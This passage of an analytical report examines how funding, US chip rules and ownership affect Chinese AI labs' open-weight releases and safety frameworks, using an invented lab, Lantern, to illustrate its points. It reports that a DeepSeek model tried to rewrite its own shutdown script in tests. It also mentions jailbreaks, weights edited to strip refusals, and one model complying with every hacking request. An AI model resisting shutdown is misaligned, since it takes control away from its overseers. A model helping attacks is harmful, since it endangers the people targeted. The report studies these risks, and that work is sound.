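Labs that are behind have less to lose by publishing their weights, and a free model may attract users who have never heard of the company. Thinking Machines' choice is consistent with this, as is OpenAI and Google's practice of publishing only their less capable models.

K3.1 Pro's open release is harder to explain this way. At launch, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot still published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But Moonshot has far fewer customers and less money than the US labs, so it may need users even when its model is nearly the best.

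Open weights also help labs reach customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese company, because those customers can run the model on their own servers or use a host in another country. NVIDIA began offering GLM-5.2 on its platform on 2 July. Zhipu advertised the model as having "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis. The US order in June gave customers abroad a reason to worry about relying on American services too. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make open models more attractive.

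Open weights can't settle every worry about Chinese models. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose training they can't fully examine. MiniMax also doesn't fit well with the explanation that labs release models openly to win customers abroad. It earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, so it should have had a strong reason to offer permissive licences, yet it restricted M2.7. However, much of that revenue came from consumer apps, whose users have little interest in downloading weights.

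There is better evidence that the shortage of chips encourages open releases. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a lab use capacity that other companies have already built. He called this an "amplifying effect" and said that chip limits make open release more attractive but don't fully explain it.

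A chip shortage can make it more profitable for a lab to publish its weights. Suppose customers want to spend 300 million yuan a year on Lantern's model, but Lantern has only enough chips to serve 100 million of that. If it keeps the weights closed, it earns 100 million. If it publishes them and collects a tenth of what other hosts earn, those hosts can serve the remaining 200 million and pay Lantern 20 million, bringing its total to 120 million.

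Now suppose Lantern has enough chips for everyone. With closed weights it earns the full 300 million. If it publishes the weights and a third of its customers move to other hosts, it earns 200 million directly and 10 million from the hosts, so publishing them costs it 90 million a year.

By this reasoning, how much money a lab has may matter more than who provided it. A lab that can afford enough chips has less reason to let others host its models. Alibaba, OpenAI and Google all have access to very large computing capacity and keep their best models closed. But a lab with little capacity may still prefer a closed model if hosts won't pay for an open one. Dina wrote in July that open-weight AI was "proving a hard way to make money".

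### The November 2026 chip rule

Chinese labs can't freely import the best US chips, so some rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop remote access from undermining existing limits on chip exports.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. High-Flyer's 2021 cluster of about 10,000 older A100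 chips had about four times the performance the rule now allows without a licence.

Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between them. Data centres that already supply this much computing to Chinese companies need a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training capacity and prefers overseas providers, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Faisal writes that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027.

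Zhipu had planned to launch its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that better protection against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) had already delayed it, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. New funding won't necessarily solve this, because the rule limits what the labs can rent abroad, however much they pay.

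The rule could make Moonshot either more or less likely to release its models openly. The new restriction probably doesn't apply to an American host that runs K3.1 Pro for its own American customers, because the host is providing computing to those customers. Open weights would then be a more valuable way for Moonshot to reach users abroad. But if Moonshot can release a major model only once a year, each model has to earn money for longer, which is a reason to keep it closed.

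### Changes after listings and large rounds

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax closed its models immediately after listing in January 2026. *GLM-5 Scales Up* confirms that Zhipu released its next main model, GLM-5, under an MIT licence. MiniMax did the same with M2.5, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"*. These releases suggest that public shareholders did not demand closed models from the start.

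Zhipu introduced stricter terms later. It added its security review in August, a month after its first large share sale, and launched GLM-5.4 as a closed model in November, two months after its second. This timing is consistent with public investors gradually pushing the company towards closed models. By then, Zhipu also particularly needed revenue because its 2027 bond repayment was approaching.

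However, GLM-5.4 has a new design that Zhipu says lets a model with about 750 billion parameters match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Publishing the weights in a usable form would show competitors much of how it works, so Zhipu would have a reason to protect the design whoever owned the company. The delay to GLM-5.5 gave Zhipu another reason, because GLM-5.4 may have to compete for longer than planned.

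Moonshot also tightened its licence in July, although it had no public shareholders. It was preparing to list, so it may have wanted to show future investors a way to earn money from open models. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training and then published the model after its large July funding round. Large private rounds therefore didn't make Moonshot close its main models.

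DeepSeek's releases and prices don't yet allow a clean comparison before and after outside investment. DeepSeek released R1 long before it had outside investors, and V4 Pro was available by mid-June 2026, before the new owners appeared in the company registry. DeepSeek raised prices in August, after its first outside round, but its investors had almost no votes and chips were becoming more expensive.

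Official limits on open release don't explain Zhipu's change well either. A general Chinese ban would have affected Moonshot, which published K3.1 Pro in early November, and MiniMax, which was still promising M4's weights in December. Officials could have asked Zhipu alone to hold back, but it has used closed models since March, which suggests a commercial decision. The Chinese government could still restrict open releases later under its technology-export rules. In the US, the November rule removed an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025.

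The type of investor explains little about which of these labs publish their models. Labs with venture, state and public shareholders released models in similar ways for most of the period, and both listed and private companies introduced tighter terms. GLM-5.4 is the best evidence that public shareholders affect releases, but it is only one model, and how it was released could have several other causes. DeepSeek's next flagship will be a useful comparison, because the company has raised about twice as much as Zhipu and none of it came from the stock market.

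## Whether funding changes safety work

DeepSeek published its first policy on severe AI risks on 3 December 2026, about six months after it first took outside money. The new investors have almost no votes, and Chinese officials had been discussing limits on powerful models since July, so the funding may not explain the policy. Ratings of other labs also show no clear link to the type of owner. Founders hold most of the votes at the best-rated lab and at two of the worst-rated ones.

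### Three kinds of safety work

"Safety" covers several kinds of work at a Chinese lab. Content control stops a chatbot from producing political material that the authorities ban. User protection deals with privacy, scams, and harm to children or people who become dependent on a chatbot. Severe-risk work is meant to stop a model from helping with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon, or from escaping its operators' control.

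A lab can do well at one of these and badly at another. An opinion article in Just Security summarizes five US government reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. In the government's tests, the models closely followed the Communist Party's views, yet one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

The table gives the reasons each type of investor would have to pay for this work, judging by its interests.

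| Investor | Content control | User protection | Severe-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Keeps the service legal | Keeps users | Depends on the founder's beliefs |
| Platform company | Protects its own apps that use the model | Protects its cloud customers | Weak, unless an attack could hit its own systems |
| State capital | Strong, because officials answer for failures | Strong, especially where children are involved | Stronger for a national body than for a city fund |
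| Venture fund | Needed for a listing | Helps a listing | Weak if the harm would come after the fund has sold |
| Public shareholders | Avoids a suspension of the service | Avoids fines and lost sales | Weak, unless they expect the company to pay for the damage |

Work on severe risks is the hardest to fund because most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Suppose Lantern, the invented lab, could spend 50 million yuan a year on safeguards that cut the yearly chance of a major cyberattack with its model from 2% to 1%. If such an attack would do 20 billion yuan of damage, the safeguards would prevent 200 million yuan of expected damage a year. But if Lantern would bear only 5% of the damage, through fines and lost sales, they would save it only 10 million yuan a year. That is less than they cost, so an investor who cares only about profit would refuse to fund them. A national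 fund that counted all damage in China would approve the spending if at least a quarter of the damage fell there. A city fund that counted only damage in its own city would almost certainly refuse.

### What the labs publish

DeepSeek's 12-page policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The comparison places the new model at one of three levels, which determines what DeepSeek must do before it publishes the weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the same levels.

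| Level | Ability in a risk area | Before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and written evidence that the model is safely below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

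These levels depend on how a model compares with the best open model. Suppose the best open model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks and Lantern's new model can complete 50%. Under a policy like DeepSeek's, Lantern's model is L2. If a competitor then publishes a model that completes 60%, Lantern's drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, though it is as capable as before. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is free to download. But if every lab used this rule, one lab's release of a more capable open model would loosen the limits on all the others.

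The ethics committee has at least seven members from departments such as management, security, legal and product. Outside experts are optional. DeepSeek also keeps the staff who test for safety separate from those who manage releases. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models.

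Zhipu had no published safety framework in early June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices. Zhipu also reported no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Zhipu has since required the largest hosts of GLM-5.3 to pass a security review, and Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. These steps address severe misuse but are not general policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

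Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine companies, including all four labs. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of the models, nine of which had results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. The review also counts minor variants and flagship models equally, which probably makes the labs look worse than a count of major models would.

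At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries pledged to write frameworks for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled those pledges by late 2025. It also notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese industry commitments that year.

### How outside experts rate the labs

The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six categories. It averaged the experts' grades in each category, then averaged the categories to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and anything below 0.7 is an F. The table leaves out Meta and the French company Mistral.

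| Lab | Main money behind it when rated | Overall | Risk testing | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cloud and chip suppliers; private investment funds | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Platform companies and other private investors | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
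| Zhipu | Public shareholders and state capital | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | SpaceX | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F |

The four US labs had all published safety frameworks, though the reviewers found serious faults in them. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger limit. The reviewers saw no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

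The index relies mainly on public information, so a lab that tests in private can look the same as one that doesn't test. It also scores companies on whether they answered the institute's survey, which Zhipu did and DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI did not. It leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax, and its DeepSeek grade predates the December policy.

A bigger problem with using these scores to study funding is that one indicator measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so the scores partly measure ownership itself. Leaving out the whole governance category would narrow the gap between Anthropic and Zhipu from about 1.8 points to between 1.5 and 1.7, so most of the gap comes from other areas, such as testing and published frameworks.

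Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tests models directly. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that its monitoring platform covers 15 developers and the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and loss of control. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, and in August that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold.

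A state research institute, CAICT, also tests Chinese models and has found high risks, but it publishes most results without naming the model, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Investors can't use anonymous results to reward the safer labs.

### What open weights add to the risk

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can protect it with filters that check questions and answers, but those filters don't come with the downloaded weights. Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model tried 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek's new policy therefore requires a separate test without filters before any open release.

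Training can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals come with the weights. CAISI tested them by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did and less often than other Chinese models.

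CAISI tested the US models with their filters on, while GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the weights, but it may be unfair to Zhipu's online service. CAISI also belongs to the department that put Zhipu on the US export blacklist, which is a reason for other testers to repeat the work. Even so, the test probably understates the potential for misuse, because people with the weights can edit them to remove the refusals. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu acknowledged it can't control how people modify GLM-5.3.

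Open models can help defenders too. Axios reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after US models refused to help.

Chinese labs can also argue that their models add little danger because stronger closed ones exist. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of building software attacks, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. But the owner of a closed model can block abusive users, which a lab can't do once it has published weights that can't be recalled. If the gap of about eight months holds and Chinese labs keep publishing weights, abilities that US companies restrict today will be free to download within a year.

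Money affects the risk of misuse indirectly. Zhipu may have kept GLM-5.4 closed to earn more from it, but the decision also kept the model's filters in place. An investor who pushes for higher sales can therefore reduce the risk without caring about safety, although outsiders then cannot inspect the weights.

### Rules that apply whoever owns the lab

China requires companies to register public chatbots and label content made with AI. Lawfare argues that China's strict AI rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control of information. It predicts that rules on hacking will follow once people use open models in ways that embarrass the party.

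The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, are the clearest case of the government forcing a lab to spend on user protection. According to 虎嗅网, they ban virtual partners for children, require ethics reviews, content management and privacy protection, and make services with many users share information with regulators. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that regulators dropped some requirements that would have been hard to apply at scale but strengthened the protection of children.

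The rules for the Chinese market matter a lot to MiniMax because its companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, were its largest source of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. But MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so the rules probably affect only a minority of its sales. No published figure shows how much they have cost the company.

Binding rules on severe risks are less developed. A new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law provides for more monitoring and better ethics guidelines but puts no new duties on developers, according to AI Safety in China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026 to discuss limits on overseas access to their best models, and that one option was to bar public release. Officials may introduce graded controls, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered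 Governance of Open Weight Models*. So far they have tolerated the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* suggests is because they didn't consider the risk unacceptable.

DeepSeek's policy fits this timetable at least as well as it fits the arrival of new investors. The policy could also help DeepSeek's reported plan to list in Shanghai, where the exchange treats safety as a sign of good technology.

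### Safety terms in investment contracts

An investor could include safety requirements in its contract with a lab. It might withhold part of the money until the lab publishes a risk framework, require reports of serious incidents, or ask for a veto over certain releases. Such terms would be the most direct evidence that funding affects safety, because they would show who asked for what and when.

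Most of the documents that might contain safety conditions are private, including DeepSeek's partnership agreements and Moonshot's prospectus. Zhipu and MiniMax have published prospectuses, but a prospectus can summarise investors' special rights without reproducing every side agreement. Zhipu's early investors lost their special rights when the company listed. City funds have mandates that list industries to support, and these could in principle include safety conditions.

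Chinese officials discussing export restrictions in July 2026 also talked about limiting funding for AI start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Such a limit would be regulation rather than a condition set by an owner, because it would also affect private investors.

### Do state owners make labs more cautious?

State ownership can make a lab more cautious only if the state cares about severe risks, its investment funds pass that concern on to the lab, and the lab then does more than regulators already require.

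The Chinese state cares about AI safety, though not consistently. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee TC260, warns that AI may come to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, but it also calls innovation the first priority. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

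This concern seems less likely to reach a lab through its shareholders. The city funds that own parts of Zhipu want local jobs and a higher share price, and most of the damage from a misused model would occur outside their cities. State investors in DeepSeek's October partnership have no votes.

The best evidence that funding changes safety work is Zhipu's safety score, which was nearly twice DeepSeek's at a time when Zhipu had many state investors and DeepSeek had none. But Alibaba Cloud, which relies on its parent's profits, scored almost exactly the same as Zhipu. The reviewers wrote that Zhipu's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation, and criticised the company's reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". State ownership therefore doesn't seem to have pushed Zhipu beyond what the rules required.

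### Does state money speed up a national race?

State money could also make labs less safe by helping them develop stronger models before anyone knows how to control them. This would happen only if the money paid for work that private investors wouldn't have funded, and if safety work didn't keep up with the faster development.

Zhipu is the strongest case of state funding affecting a lab's growth, because it would probably have grown more slowly without its city and district funds. The case is weaker for DeepSeek, which had more willing investors than it needed, so private money could probably have replaced much of what the state supplied.

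The second step doesn't depend on state owners. US labs, which rely almost entirely on private money, have also weakened their promises to pause, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Chinese government has considered limits that would slow the spread of its labs' best models. Its motive may be to keep technology from leaking abroad, but a lab that can't publish a model has less to gain from rushing it out. State capital probably helped Zhipu keep competing, but the race would have continued without it.

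### Does founder control protect safety work?

A founder with most of the votes can pay for safety work that other shareholders would cut. Voting control only helps if the founder wants the work done and the other shareholders would object to it.

DeepSeek's policy somewhat supports the argument, because Liang could commit the company to delaying its most capable open releases without asking anyone. Anthropic, where the founders also hold a majority of the votes, has the highest score in the index.

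Other facts also count heavily against it. DeepSeek scored 0.47 when it had no outside investors and Liang was free to run it as he chose. xAI, which Elon Musk controls through SpaceX, scored 0.65. OpenAI came second although no founder controls it.

Founder control thus seems to increase the influence of the founder's beliefs, whatever they are. It can also make safety commitments less durable, because the person who adopts a policy can usually drop it. DeepSeek's ethics committee consists mainly of its own staff, and Liang could presumably replace its members or rewrite its rules. Anthropic's founders didn't prevent the company's retreat from its pledge to pause, and may well have supported it. No public record shows a shareholder at any of the four Chinese labs trying to cut safety work, so the idea that founders need protection from investors to preserve that work is still untested.

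### Do stock markets punish caution or accidents?

Public shareholders might sell a lab's shares if it spends too much on safety, but they would first have to notice the spending, which Hong Kong doesn't require companies to report. They can see a delayed model or lower sales, and either one puts more pressure on a company that soon has to repay its bonds, as Zhipu does.

Zhipu's grade fell after its listing, from D in the winter 2025 index to D- in summer 2026. DeepSeek's fell further over the same period, from D to F, without a listing or any outside investor. Both grades therefore probably fell for a shared reason, or because the reviewers' standards changed. Caution, at least, didn't put off Moonshot's private investors. Its October 2026 round closed in the same month that it launched K3.1 Pro with deliberately reduced hacking skills. K3.1 Pro was still one of the best models in the world,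 so this caution had done little to hurt Moonshot's competitiveness.

A more hopeful argument is that shareholders punish companies for accidents, which gives managers a reason to prevent them. This works only if investors can trace the harm to the company and expect it to cost the company money. Both conditions are easier to meet when a product harms its users than when someone misuses downloaded weights. If a hacker runs a modified copy of GLM-5.3, Zhipu has no customer record of the hacker and may not be legally responsible.

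Even a visible scandal may not deter investors. The Future of Life Institute cites reports that people used xAI's Grok to create sexual images of real people, including minors. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, still listed at a valuation of US$1.75 trillion. However, rockets and satellites account for much of SpaceX's business, so its valuation is a poor measure of how investors judged xAI.

An accident at one company can also hurt another company's shareholders. 虎嗅网 notes that Chinese authorities issued the companion rules soon after the suicide of an American who had talked at length with Google's Gemini, a death the family blames on the chatbot. If that case influenced the rules, MiniMax's shareholders are losing money because of an accident at another company. A lab has less to gain from being the safest if its investors expect to lose money from competitors' accidents anyway. Regulation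 avoids this problem by making every company meet the same standard.

### What a comparison of so few labs can show

Founder-controlled companies have both the highest and lowest scores, while Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, which are funded in very different ways, scored within 0.01 of each other. No one type of owner therefore guarantees good safety work. The scores can't rule out a smaller effect, because every Chinese lab in the index scored below 1, and companies in the index differ in country, chip supply and income as well as ownership. Moonshot and MiniMax have no score, so the index doesn't rate any Chinese lab that depends mainly on venture funds and platform companies.

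DeepSeek's next grade will be the first to cover the company since it took outside money. The new policy alone will probably raise it. Even a large rise won't show that investors caused it, because DeepSeek has also gained far more cash for testing, come closer to a listing and faced more official attention.
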